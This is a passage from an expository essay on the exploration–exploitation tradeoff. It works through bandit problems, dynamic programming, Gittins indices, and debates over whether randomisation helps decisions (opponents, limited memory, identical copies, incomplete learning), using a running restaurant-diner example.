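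D has by far the lowest mean and is less likely than B to beat A. But when D does beat A, it does so by about 18 on average, compared with 6.4 for B. The uncertainty helps D because the agent can drop it after one round if it is bad and choose it in every later round if it is good.

With one or two later rounds, she should take A. With three to five, B is the best option to try. Trying D becomes better than always taking A at five later rounds, and better than trying B at six. With 20 later rounds, trying D gains about 71 over always taking A, and trying B gains about 35. An agent that picks its first option uniformly at random from all four gains about 25 on average, because half the time it picks A, from which it learns nothing, or C, which loses 7 for almost no benefit. Even if it picks at random from only B, C and D, it gains about 33 on average.

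The random agent therefore does better than one that never tries anything, and the defender was right that always choosing A is a mistake in a long game. But the calculation supports trying D once, at the beginning, and then choosing according to the result, rather than choosing D "from time to time".

These figures depend on the simplifications. In the original example, A was uncertain too, so the agent could learn something even by taking the greedy choice. If A turned out to be worth less than 5, she could switch to B. That option is worth about 0.42 per later round, and she gives up nothing to get it. Limiting her to one trial also matters. With 20 rounds left after the first, letting her try B whenever D disappoints her raises her expected gain from about 71 to about 95.

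Noise makes a trial of D less valuable. If D's payoff varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 30, a single trial is only weak evidence of its average. The gain per later round then falls from 4.53 to about 1.97, and it takes 11 later rounds instead of 5 to make up for the payoff lost by trying D once.

The calculation also treats the numbers as utilities that can be added together. D has about a 2 percent chance of being worth −70 or less. If the numbers were dollars, a loss that large might bankrupt the agent and end the game, which is why the critic mentioned gambler's ruin. An agent should include that danger in the utilities before comparing trials.

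### Working backwards from the last meal

If the agent can make more than one trial, she has to plan what she will do after each possible result. Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming, found a way to do this without listing every policy. Bellman (1954) wrote f_N(p) for the most that an agent can get from N stages when she starts in state p. Her first decision changes the state, and the most she can get after that is, by definition, the best return from N − 1 stages starting in the new state. So she only needs to pick the first decision that leads to the best such continuation.

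In a bandit problem, the state is what the agent believes about the options. Payoffs arrive at every round, and she doesn't know in advance how a trial will change her beliefs, so the recursion becomes

Vₙ(b) = maxₐ [ r(a, b) + E Vₙ₋₁(b′) ]

Here Vₙ(b) is the most she can expect from n remaining rounds with beliefs b, r(a, b) is the expected payoff of option a now, and b′ stands for her beliefs after she sees the result. E is the average over the possible results. Learning has value in this formula only because better-informed beliefs lead to a higher Vₙ₋₁, and there is no separate bonus for curiosity.

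Each plate the diner orders is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). She knows that the chicken is good 60 percent of the time. A new dish has an unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s good plates of it and f bad ones, the probability that the next plate is good is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This is 1/2 before she has tasted the dish, 2/3 after one good plate, and 1/3 after one bad plate.

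At the last meal she should order the chicken, since its expected value is 0.6 and the new dish's is 0.5. With two meals left, ordering the chicken both times gives 1.2. If she tries the new dish first, she expects 0.5 from that meal. Half the time it is good and she orders it again, with an expected 2/3, and half the time it is bad and she goes back to the chicken for 0.6. The total is 1.133, which is less than 1.2, so she should stay with the chicken.

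Each result is used to calculate the next. With three meals left, trying the new dish gives 1.783, slightly less than the 1.8 from the chicken, so she should order the chicken. With four meals left, trying the new dish gives 2.433 and the chicken gives 2.4, so she should order the new dish. She then keeps ordering it until she gets a bad plate, after which she returns to the chicken.

Feynman's diner could expect 2.54 in the same position, because one taste told her exactly what the new dish was worth.

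The trial's small advantage of 0.033 comes entirely from her being able to go back to the chicken if the first plate is good but a later one is bad. If she had to commit after the first plate, she would expect 0.5 from that plate, plus 3 × 2/3 if it was good or 3 × 0.6 if it was bad. That averages exactly 2.4, the same as the chicken.

The recursion takes the best option at every step. Tossing a coin between two dishes is worth the average of the two, so it can't beat the better one. The best plan can still go wrong. If the new dish is good nine times out of ten but the first plate happens to be bad, she will eat the chicken for the other three meals.

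The main drawback of the recursion is the number of belief states. With two unfamiliar dishes, she could have any of 176,851 different records of good and bad plates after 100 meals, which a computer can handle easily. With ten dishes there are about 5 × 10²¹, far too many to work through.

### The Gittins index

In the 1970s, John Gittins and D. M. Jones showed that for one important class of bandit problems, the agent can evaluate each option separately. Their method requires geometric discounting, in which a payoff t rounds from now is multiplied by βᵗ, with β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.9, we can think of each meal as having a 10 percent chance of being the diner's last.

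The Gittins index of an option is the highest average payoff per round that the agent can get from it if she may abandon it whenever she likes. Both the payoffs and the rounds are discounted:

G = max over τ of E[X₀ + βX₁ + … + β^(τ−1)X_(τ−1)] / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)]

The X's are the option's payoffs and τ is the round at which she stops, which may depend on what she has seen so far. For the new dish with β at 0.9, ordering it once gives an average of 0.5. If she orders it until the first bad plate, the average rises to 0.677, because she drops the worst dishes quickly and stays longer with the good ones. The best stopping rule, which lets her continue after a bad plate if she has already had enough good ones, gives about 0.70.

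So the diner should prefer the new dish to any familiar dish with a known success rate below 0.70, even though she expects the new one to be good only half the time. The extra 0.20 is the value to her of being able to learn about the dish and then keep or drop it. If β is only 0.5, she has much less future in which to use what she learns, and the index falls to about 0.56.

*Gittins Allocation Indices* describes the index as combining the expected payoff of an action with the value of the information it gives. For some values of β, published tables list the index by how often an action has been tried and how often it has succeeded. An agent with such a table just looks up the index of each action and takes the action with the highest one.

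An option may have a high index for reasons other than uncertainty. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* describes two machines with queues of payoffs, one starting 3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 1 and the other 5, 6, 2, 15, 2, 7. Suppose an agent knows both queues, nothing comes after these numbers, and β is 0.9. The first machine has an index of about 7.2 and the second about 6.7. The agent should therefore take the 3 before the 5, because doing so lets it reach the 10 and the 12 sooner.

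A fairly short argument shows why separate calculations produce the best overall plan. Suppose a casino charges for every play and initially sets each machine's charge equal to its index. At that charge, a player can just break even on the machine if she stops at the right time. Whenever a machine's index falls below its charge, the casino lowers the charge to match and never raises it.

No policy can make an expected profit under these charges, so the payoffs from any policy are worth at most the charges the player pays. A player who always chooses the machine with the highest index breaks even, because she never leaves a machine while it is worth more than its charge. She also pays the highest charges first, and since later charges count for less, no other policy results in a higher total of discounted charges. Her payoffs therefore equal the most any policy could earn.

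The argument works only if playing one machine leaves the others unchanged. Otherwise the series of charges on each machine would depend on when the player played it. The machines must also be independent, so that she learns nothing about one by playing another. She has to play exactly one at a time, with no penalty for switching. But each machine's payoffs may depend on its own past in complicated ways. El Karoui and Karatzas (1993), in *General Gittins index processes in discrete time*, proved that the index remains optimal without the usual assumption that a machine's current state contains everything relevant about its history.

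Real restaurants can easily violate these conditions. The diner who ordered steak after hearing about the frog legs used one dish as evidence about another, so his dishes weren't independent. If a diner grows tired of chicken and recovers her appetite for it while she eats other things, the chicken's value to her changes even when she doesn't order it.

The index can also be misleading when the number of meals is fixed. Suppose two meals are left, without discounting. The lentils are either always good or always bad, with equal odds. The dumplings are always good with probability 0.3, and otherwise good half the time. The index over two meals is 0.667 for the lentils and 0.682 for the dumplings. Yet she expects 1.325 good meals if she starts with the lentils and only 1.3 if she starts with the dumplings. Starting with the lentils is better because, if they are bad, she can switch to the dumplings,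 which have a 65 percent chance of being good, whereas if she starts with the dumplings and they are bad, both dishes have only an even chance of being good at her last meal.

### What to do when the exact answer costs too much

When the Gittins conditions hold, the diner has far less to calculate. She needs one index for each possible record of a single dish, and there are only 5,151 such records with up to 100 plates. The same table of indices works for any number of dishes, provided she starts with the same beliefs about each. Calculating the table usually means ignoring meals in the distant future, but with β at 0.9, anything more than 100 meals away counts for less than 0.003 percent of its value.

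When they don't hold, the agent can still use the index as an approximation. In the example with the lentils and dumplings, the wrong first choice leaves her total less than 2 percent below the best total.

Another approach is to work out the value of a single trial by assuming that no more learning will follow, as in the calculation with the four options. This needs little computing, but it can overlook options that would look best only after several good results. The diner from the earlier example has found the chicken good at 30 of 50 meals and the curry at 2 of 5. One more good plate would raise her estimate for the curry only from 0.4 to 0.5, which is still below the chicken's 0.6. No single result could change her next choice, so this method values the trial at zero. But three good plates in a row would put the curry ahead, so trying it may be worthwhile if she has many meals left.

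The agent can look further ahead, though the computation required grows quickly with each additional step, or it can replace the calculation with a simple bonus, as UCB1 does. The Gittins index is an average payoff the agent can expect to achieve, so it can't exceed 1 for a dish that is either good or bad. UCB1 gave the curry a score of 1.76, so its bonus doesn't measure how much the diner would gain from another plate.

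## The argument that a coin never helps, and where its premises fail

In the example with the four options and 20 later rounds, an agent that picked its first option at random gained less than one that tried D. Its expected gain was just the average of what the four options offered. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so an agent who is about to draw lots always has at least one option that is as good as the draw or better. In symbols, if the draw selects option aᵢ with probability rᵢ, then

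EU(draw) = r₁·EU(a₁) + … + rₖ·EU(aₖ) ≤ the highest EU(aᵢ)

The two sides are equal only when every option the draw might select is tied for best. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, concludes that standard utility theory permits coin tosses between tied options but never requires them. He also connects this with the value of information, because a person who decides by coin chooses to know less about her next act than she could.

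The argument also applies when the options are whole policies. Suppose a diner plans to toss a coin at every meal, with odds that depend on what she has eaten so far. She could instead toss all the coins she might need before the first meal and write the results on a card. From then on, she would be following a deterministic policy. Her original plan is therefore equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random, and at least one of those policies has an expected utility as high as the plan's. Game theorists call the step from the coins to the card Kuhn's theorem.

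Icard states more generally that chance can't be strictly useful if a mixture of choices is never valued above the weighted average of its parts, as is the case with expected utility. Defending the coin therefore requires a situation in which a mixture is valued above that average.

The argument is only about chance, so the best deterministic policy may still try new dishes often, as Feynman's does. The argument also doesn't imply that every deterministic agent does better than a random one. A diner who always orders the chicken can do much worse than one who sometimes picks a dish at random.

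### The combination lock

In *Worse Than Random*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) explains how adding randomness can improve a bad method. He imagines a push-button lock with 20 numbers and four steps, which makes 160,000 combinations. An agent that keeps entering 0-0-0-0 has one chance in 160,000 of ever opening the lock. An agent that guesses at random each time needs 160,000 attempts on average, and has a 37 percent chance of not having opened it after that many. An agent that tries the combinations in order needs about 80,000 attempts on average and never more than 160,000.

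Randomness improves the first agent because that agent ignores its earlier failure. The combination stays the same, so 0-0-0-0 can't work the second time. If the lock changed its combination every second, all three agents would do equally well. Yudkowsky concludes that randomness helps only where the original method does worse than chance, and that anyone who knows why it does worse can use that knowledge to design a method that does better than chance.

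But going in order isn't always better. He mentions dials that accept any number within two places of the right one. A round dial with 40 numbers and three turns has 64,000 combinations. An agent that starts at 0-0-0 and tries them in order needs about 26,000 attempts on average, because most of its attempts are right next to combinations that have already failed. Random guessing needs only 512 on average. An agent that knows about the tolerance can beat chance by moving in steps of five, which takes about 257 attempts on average and 512 at most. But an agent that doesn't know about it would do far better to guess at random than to try every combination in order.

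The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom both Icard and Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) quote, held that for every randomised method there is a non-random one that performs better but requires more thinking. Much of the disagreement is about that extra thinking. Yudkowsky makes exceptions for intelligent adversaries and for cases where using all one's knowledge would take more effort than it is worth. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt accepts the averaging argument for an agent with a prior and a utility function, but argues in *The Power of Noise* (2014) that in many situations people should not reason as if they were such an agent.

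### Opponents, predictors and onlookers

The averaging argument assumes that an act has the same utility whether the agent chose it by coin or by deliberation. This is false when somebody reacts to how she chooses. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows a player's method beats every fixed choice, but a player who picks each move with probability one third wins as often as she loses. Zollman discusses a case in which a woman must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death will go wherever a perfect predictor expects her. She will die whichever city she chooses, unless she tosses a coin that the predictor can't foresee, which gives her an even chance of surviving.

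Yudkowsky accepts such cases but denies that the coin adds any intelligence to the player's strategy. He argues that she still wins only a third of the time and has merely kept her opponent's intelligence from helping. Steinhardt replies that the opponent need only be better at the game, not superhuman. Zollman gives a real example from poker. Whenever the professional Annie Duke adapted her play against Erik Seidel, who knew her well, he adapted faster. She switched to a strategy that limited how much she could lose, and beat him.

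A committed Bayesian assigns a probability to everything she is unsure of, including an opponent's next move. If she thinks he is even slightly more likely to play rock than scissors or paper, then paper is strictly better than any random choice. That conclusion follows from her probabilities, but she may suspect that he has foreseen this reasoning, and then she has no stable probability to work with.

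A player is protected if her opponent is uncertain what she will do, even if she is certain herself. Zollman illustrates this with a simplified poker game from a 1949 paper by Richard Bellman and David Blackwell. Both players put in $1. The responder's card shows a number between 0 and 1 that both can see, say 0.5. The bettor's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only he sees it. He may bet $2, and the responder then matches the bet or gives up the pot. The bettor should always bet with a number above 0.5, and with a lower one he should bluff half the time. He could toss a coin to decide when to bluff, or he could bluff whenever his number is below 0.25 and never when it is between 0.25 and 0.5. Either way, one in three of his bets is a bluff, and the responder gains nothing by matching a bet. The bettor doesn't need a coin because the deal is already random.

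Sometimes the other person will cooperate only if a coin flip determines the outcome. In an example of Steinhardt's, a seller values an object at $800 and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500, so they can't agree on a sale. But if the buyer pays $450 for a 50 percent chance at the object, each of them gains $50 on average. The seller would rather take the $450 and keep the object, but no buyer would accept that.

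Nobody in these cases is looking for a better option, so they concern randomness alone. An opponent can also interfere with a search. If he knows that you will try the 160,000 combinations in order, he can set the lock to the last one. If you shuffle the order at random first, you need about 80,000 attempts on average whatever he sets. You still search as thoroughly as before, and the shuffle only keeps him from knowing the order.

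### Choosing without a prior

Without probabilities, an agent can't calculate the expected utilities that the averaging argument compares. Zollman describes a traveller choosing between a short trip, which goes badly if her first flight is late, and a long trip, which is safe but tedious. She knows only that the probability of a delay is between 20 and 70 percent. Suppose the short trip is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one, while the long trip is worth 0.2 without a delay and 0.8 with one, because she is pleased to have avoided the trouble.

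| Choice | Expected utility if a delay is 20% likely | Expected utility if it is 70% likely | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long trip | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Fair coin | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

If she wants the highest guaranteed expected utility, she should toss the coin. For any single probability of delay, one of the trips is at least as good as the coin, but which one depends on the probability, and she doesn't have a single probability. But if the coin picks the short trip, her guarantee drops to 0.30, and she wishes she had booked the long one. Zollman thinks any theory on which a mixture is strictly better than its parts faces some version of this problem, because the agent will be unhappy to learn how the coin landed.

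Computer scientists often do without a prior by proving guarantees for the worst case. Yudkowsky examines one such guarantee, in which randomness seems to produce better predictions. A program receives yes-or-no predictions from n experts. It gives each expert a starting weight of 1 and halves that weight after each mistake. If the program always follows the side with more weight, it makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes, where m is the number that the best expert makes. If it instead predicts "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight on "yes", it makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes on average. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the limit is 33 for the first method and about 19 for the second.

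The worst case for the deterministic program is a series of rounds in which slightly more than half the weight is on the wrong side. It then errs every time, while the random program errs only about half the time. Yudkowsky points out that the proof in effect protects against an environment that can foresee everything about the program except its coin tosses. If the environment also had a copy of the random numbers, the better guarantee would disappear. He predicts that the deterministic version will do better on ordinary problems, where nothing is working against the program and some experts are right more than half the time. The guarantees can't confirm or refute this prediction, because a smaller maximum number of mistakes doesn't imply fewer actual mistakes. Neither program explores, because each gets the same feedback whatever it predicts.

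Random exploration does matter in the worst-case version of bandit problems. Suppose a malicious cook knows a diner's policy and can prepare each of two dishes well or badly at every meal. If her policy is deterministic, he can predict her order, spoil that dish and cook the other one well. After 100 meals she has had no good ones, although one of the two dishes was good at least 50 times. If she tosses a fair coin at each meal instead, she can expect 50 good meals, provided the cook can't foresee the toss. More refined random rules, which learn from past meals, can bring her average shortfall per meal, compared with always ordering the dish that was better overall, as close to zero as one likes if she eats there long enough.

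Scheduled exploration is especially vulnerable to this cook. If the diner tries new dishes on visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the cook can spoil them on those visits alone, and she will never find out how good they usually are. Choosing the trial visits at random avoids this weakness, because the cook then doesn't know which meals are trials. Most kitchens have no such cook, and a diner who is confident that hers doesn't can keep her timetable.

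Steinhardt defends worst-case reasoning even where there is no enemy, because programmers write software that others will reuse in unpredictable ways. If a piece of software worked well only when its inputs followed a certain probability distribution, everyone who used it in their own programs would have to ensure that the inputs did so, and so would everyone who used those programs. A sorting program that makes some of its choices at random avoids this problem, since no particular list is sure to slow it down.

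Icard concludes more modestly that an agent may have to act before it has worked out a sensible prior, and should then take whatever looks best at that moment, which may be a coin toss. A footballer taking a penalty has no time to model the goalkeeper, but he can pick a side at random and be sure of at least an even chance that the goalkeeper goes the other way. More thought might have led him to a deterministic choice, but that doesn't help him during the kick. Icard calls this rationale banal, though he thinks it accounts for most of the familiar intuitions in favour of randomising.

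### Randomised experiments

Researchers who test a treatment usually choose at random who receives it. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that no one could list all the differences between subjects that might affect the result. With enough subjects, random assignment tends to balance all these differences across the groups, including those the researcher has never thought of.

Bayesians object that random assignment can produce unbalanced groups. Icard gives the example of an experiment with four participants, two of whom have the only attribute that could influence the outcome. The researcher should put one of those two in each group. If she draws two people at random for the treatment, there is a one-in-three chance that the two with the attribute end up in the same group, and she then learns much less from the experiment. For an attribute she knows nothing about, any assignment looks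 equally good to her beforehand, so she may use a coin but doesn't have to.

Steinhardt thinks this asks too much of the researcher. People often run experiments because they understand a subject poorly, so a researcher who had to model every possible influence first would be pretending to know things she doesn't. In a study of a job training programme, for instance, any non-random way of dividing people into groups might be related to something else that affects their earnings.

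The case for the coin is stronger when the researcher has to convince someone else. Jay Kadane and Teddy Seidenfeld distinguish experiments to learn from experiments to prove. In Zollman's version, Bob suspects that Ann would put the patients likeliest to recover in the group whose treatment she favours. A coin takes the assignment out of her hands, so he has less reason to dismiss her results. It does so by changing what an onlooker believes, and if Ann could choose a more informative assignment and make Bob think it was random, she would learn more that way. (He adds that ethics may forbid this.)

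Fisher's best-known experiment shows what random order adds. A woman claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first, and he gave her eight cups, four of each kind. If the order is random and she can't taste the difference, she has one chance in 70 of identifying all eight, whatever her guessing habits. If Fisher had made up the order himself, her chance would depend on whether she thought as he did.

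Experiments are a kind of deliberate exploration, since the researcher runs them to learn something. Chance only determines which subject gets which treatment. That assignment can also combine deliberation with chance, as in I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial that a commenter on Steinhardt's essay brought up. The researchers use patients' biological markers and the results so far to set the odds of each treatment, then assign treatments at random according to those odds.

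### Too little memory

The diner who tossed all her coins in advance had to keep the results on a card. An agent with very little memory cannot store such results, and Icard shows that chance can then be strictly useful, even if the agent's designer has a prior and unlimited time to think.

His main example comes from work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover around 1970. An agent watches tosses of a coin that lands heads either 99 or 90 percent of the time, with both equally likely beforehand, and has to guess which. With a full record of the tosses it would soon be almost certain, but it has only two internal states, one for each guess, so it remembers only its current guess.

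The best deterministic agent of this kind starts by guessing "99" and switches permanently to "90" when it sees the first tail. Even the 99-percent coin eventually lands tails, so this agent ends up guessing "90" whichever coin it has. It is right about 68 percent of the time after 100 tosses and 57 percent after 200, and after 500 it does barely better than chance.

The best random agent also switches to "90" at a tail. But each time it sees heads while guessing "90", it has about a 3 percent chance of switching back to "99". With the 99-percent coin, it leaves the right guess about once in 100 tosses and returns to it after about 30. With the 90-percent coin, it leaves the wrong guess after about 10 tosses and returns to it after about 33. With either coin, it is right about 77 percent of the time, however long it watches.

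This doesn't contradict the arithmetic of averages. A mixture of two-state deterministic agents can't do better than the best of them, but the random agent isn't equivalent to any such mixture. To reproduce its behaviour with coins tossed in advance, an agent would have to remember its place in the list of results. With more memory, it could count tails and do better than 77 percent without acting randomly.

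Zollman considers forgetfulness perhaps the strongest argument for randomising. His example is a professor who drives home past two identical barns and must turn just after the second. Getting home is worth 3 to her, turning after the first barn is worth 0, and never turning is worth 1. When she sees a barn, she can't remember whether she has already passed one. She gets 0 if she always turns and 1 if she never does. If she turns with probability p at each barn, her expected payoff is 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which reaches its maximum of 9/8 at p = 1/4.

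Her plan is hard to carry out, though. When she reaches a barn, she calculates that it is the second one with probability 3/7. Turning now would be worth 9/7, which is more than she expected from the plan, so she is tempted to turn for certain. But if she reasoned like this at every barn, she would always turn at the first.

Limited memory matters for exploration too, although neither the two-state guesser nor the professor is exploring. The guesser sees the same tosses whatever it guesses, and the professor isn't trying to find a better destination. To go through the lock's combinations in order, an agent has to remember the last one it tried, which takes 18 bits. An agent that forgets every attempt, and has no other changing input, must either enter the same combination forever or guess at random. More thinking wouldn't give it a better method unless it decided to write down its attempts.

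Pigeons seem to respond to the same limit. Icard describes a 1993 experiment by Armando Machado in which birds pecked a left or a right key and got food more often the more evenly they produced all sequences of a given length. For single pecks the best pattern is alternation, and for pairs it is left-left-right-right, repeated. The birds learned both. For triples, the shortest pattern that works has eight pecks (LLLRLRRR). None of the birds found it, and almost all came to peck in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from coin tossing. Icard compares their task to searching for a sequence that wins a prize. He allows that the pattern may have been hard to discover as well as hard to remember.

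### When thinking has a price

For an agent with enough memory but limited time, the question is whether the deterministic method in Jaynes's remark takes too long. Computer scientists make this question precise by comparing two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a deterministic program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. BPP contains the problems that a program that may toss coins can solve within the same kind of time limit, with a probability of at least, say, 99 percent of being right on every input. Nobody has proved that the two classes are the same, but according to Icard, most researchers believe they are. If so, coins never make an infeasible problem of this kind feasible.

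Steinhardt argues that if randomness were obviously useless, this should be easy to prove, yet the problem has been open for decades. The averaging argument shows that, given a probability for each input, some fixed sequence of coin results does at least as well on average as the random program. This doesn't prove that randomness is useless, because the program has to work on every input, and a sequence that works for one may fail on another.

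Steinhardt also expects that a proof would come from better pseudo-random numbers. A program would then replace the coin with a deterministic imitation, without anyone having reasoned more carefully about the problem. This would show that chance is dispensable, but it would hardly vindicate Jaynes's claim that extra thought always finds something better. One commenter on the essay asked whether a decent pseudo-random program had ever done worse than true randomness when there was no intelligent opponent, and another answered that no practical case was known.

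The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, is testing a related idea on neural networks. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that, given a short enough explanation of the network's structure, a procedure without random sampling can always be at least as accurate in about the same time. Knowing the structure can save many samples. Suppose an event occurs only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Waiting for the event itself takes about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in all.

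So far ARC has results for special cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes estimating the average output of wide networks with random weights more accurately than by sampling, without ever running the networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the theorems and experiments. Trained networks are harder, and a good explanation may exist without anyone being able to find it. This work concerns estimation rather than exploration, but it limits the extra thinking in Jaynes's remark, since the non-random method must match the random one without taking much longer.

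Probably the most common practical reason to use chance in exploration is that working out the best plan for a long series of choices is generally infeasible, as it was for the diner with ten unfamiliar dishes, who had too many possible belief states to consider. Thompson sampling needs only one random draw per dish. The averaging argument still implies that some deterministic policy does at least as well given her prior, but she may not be able to find it in time. Her limited computation justifies using a simple method, but a simple deterministic rule might serve her just as well, so a random method is justified only if it is the best simple one she has.

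### Copies that have to differ

Suppose someone makes an exact copy of an agent and asks both to name either 0 or 1. They win a million dollars if their answers differ and nothing if they match. They have the same memories, see the same things and can't communicate. If they follow a deterministic policy, they give the same answer and lose. If each tosses its own coin, they win half the time.

If each copy independently answers 1 with probability p, the copies win with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 but one half at p = 1/2, so here the mixture is worth more than either fixed answer. Each copy needs its own coin, which gives it an input that the other doesn't have. If both saw the same toss, or identical cards with results written down in advance, they would again give the same answer. Labels would work even better than coins, because copies marked "first" and "second"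 could agree on a rule and win every time.

Identical searchers have the same problem. Two copies that both go through the lock's combinations in order make the same attempts, so the second copy contributes nothing and they need about 80,000 rounds on average. If each shuffles the order with its own random numbers, one of them opens the lock after about 53,000 rounds on average. If they have labels and use them to split the combinations, they need about 40,000. Chance improves exploration here even though there is no opponent and each copy has a prior and plenty of memory and time to think.

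The copies don't have to be exact. Zollman discusses a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too crowded. If everyone in town has the same information and follows the same deterministic rule, either all of them go or none do. A rule that tells each person to go with a certain probability fills the bar to about the right level, and it is easier to announce than a list of who may go on which night. But once the others follow the rule with the right odds, going and staying at home are equally good for each person, so she has no reason to toss the coin.

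## When optimal exploration stops too early

The averaging argument ranks policies by the agent's own prior and utility function. A policy can be best by that standard and still leave the agent permanently choosing the worse of two options. This is a serious argument for exploring more than an agent would if it only maximised expected utility, and it doesn't depend on opponents, poor memory or identical copies.

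Suppose again that a diner knows the chicken is good 60 percent of the time and considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for a new dish. She plans to keep coming back, and each meal counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it. Her best policy is to order the dish with the higher Gittins index, which is the highest average payoff she can get from a dish if she may drop it at any time. The chicken's index is 0.6 and the new dish's is about 0.70 at first, so she tries the new dish. If the first plate is bad, the new dish's index falls to about 0.50 and she goes back to the chicken.

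She never tries the new dish again. She has nothing left to learn about the chicken, so its index stays at 0.6, and the new dish's index can't rise while she doesn't order it. If the new dish is good 80 percent of the time, there is a 20 percent chance that the first plate is bad and she gives it up. She also goes back to the chicken if the first plate is good and the next two are bad, which happens about 3 percent of the time. Altogether she has at least a 23 percent chance of giving up the better dish forever.

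*Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) provides free software for calculating such indices. The method pairs the uncertain option with a known one and adjusts the known payoff until the agent is indifferent between them. For a discount factor of 0.75, Gittins's 1979 table, partly reproduced in *Gittens Index* (2019), lists an index of 0.62 for an untried option with this prior and 0.43 after one failure. These values also lie on either side of 0.6, so a less patient diner would give up just as quickly.

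### Why she is right to stop

After one bad plate of the new dish, the diner thinks the next has a 1/3 chance of being good, so ordering it instead of the chicken gives her 0.267 fewer good plates on average. But she might learn that the new dish is better. She thinks there is a 16 percent chance that it is, in which case its rate of good plates is higher by 0.133 on average. Knowing its true rate would therefore gain her about 0.021 good plates per later meal. With discounting, all her later meals together count as much as nine meals now, so the total gain would be about 0.19 good plates. That is less than the 0.267 she would give up, even on the generous assumption that a single plate would reveal the true rate.

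She may be wrong about this dish. In a hundred restaurants with new dishes of this kind, the first plate is bad in about fifty. The chicken is the better dish in 42 of those, and she is wrong in the other 8. All fifty look the same to her, so a rule that made her try the new dish again would have to apply in all of them, and on average she would lose more than she gained.

She makes this mistake less often if she is more patient. By the same calculation, she gives up after at most three bad plates in a row with a discount factor of 0.99, and after at most seven with 0.9999. A dish that is good 80 percent of the time starts with seven bad plates only about once in 78,000 cases. But for any discount factor below 1, some run of bad plates is long enough to end the trials, and the better dish can produce that run by chance.

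For very patient agents, the Gittins index behaves like the upper confidence bounds that make UCB1 try neglected options. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves this for bell-shaped payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.99, an option's index is close to the 99th percentile of the agent's beliefs about the option's true average payoff, and the approximation improves as the factor approaches 1. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) proves that a version for a fixed number of rounds, also with bell-shaped payoffs and priors, has losses close to the lowest possible, even when they are measured by the true payoffs rather than the agent's prior. So an agent that explores optimally over a long series of choices doesn't generally try options too few times.

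The diner also does better when the menu has several untried dishes. Each has an index of 0.70, so after a bad first plate she moves on to the next new dish and returns to the chicken only when no new dishes are left. She may still have dropped the best dish on the menu, but she will often end up with another that beats the chicken.

### Incomplete learning

Economists call it incomplete learning when an agent's beliefs settle before reaching the truth. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who can charge one of a limited number of prices, doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each, and discounts future profits. Even if the seller follows the best possible policy, he may never learn what his customers would pay. Two sellers with the same beliefs and the same kind of customers can therefore settle on different prices, and one of them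 will charge the wrong price for good. This may partly explain why shops charge different prices for the same thing.

Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, showed that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a general class of bandit problems. They assumed that an option's payoffs don't depend on how often the agent has tried it, and that the agent's beliefs about an option change only when it tries that option. Following the Gittins index is optimal under these conditions, so the failure to learn doesn't come from a mistake in planning.

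The result doesn't hold for every problem in which an agent learns by acting. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved that an agent's beliefs converge under general conditions, but in some problems they may not converge to the truth even if the agent follows the best policy.

The diner stops learning even though she could learn completely while giving up almost nothing. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, showed that an agent can always learn everything its data could reveal by following a policy whose value is arbitrarily close to that of the best one. Suppose the diner goes back to the chicken after her one bad plate, but orders the new dish at every hundredth meal from then on and switches to it if its record becomes better than the chicken's. She will eventually find out which is better. Since the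 hundredth meal from now counts for only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of a meal today, she loses less than 0.00002 of a good plate today from all the extra trials together.

She won't make even this tiny sacrifice, because the benefits lie just as far in the future and count for just as little. Anyone who objects that she will eat the worse dish forever is giving each future meal the same weight as the present one, but she gives future meals less. If she weighted them equally, exploring more would already score higher on her own utility function. The objector therefore needs a reason to judge her by a utility function that isn't hers.

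The meaning of the discount factor also matters. Goel and Goodman (2009), in *Lecture 5*, give the rule of thumb that a factor of 0.9 suits someone planning for about ten periods. If each meal has a 10 percent chance of being the diner's last, she will eat ten on average, and the infinite horizon is a mathematical convenience. A better complaint would be that people often discount too heavily by their own later standards, but that is a complaint about impatience and would apply equally to someone who never had to explore.

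### When greedy choice is enough

The diner's plan takes a little account of the future. An agent that always makes the greedy choice takes none, so one unlucky early result can make it abandon the best option permanently. But greedy choice sometimes works, and *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the exact conditions.

In some problems, trying one option can tell an agent about another. Suppose a diner knows that the kitchen employs one of several possible cooks and how good each cook's dishes are on average. The cook is actually Ana, whose chicken is worth 0.6 and whose curry is worth 0.8. The diner decides which cook best fits her meals so far, then orders that cook's best dish.

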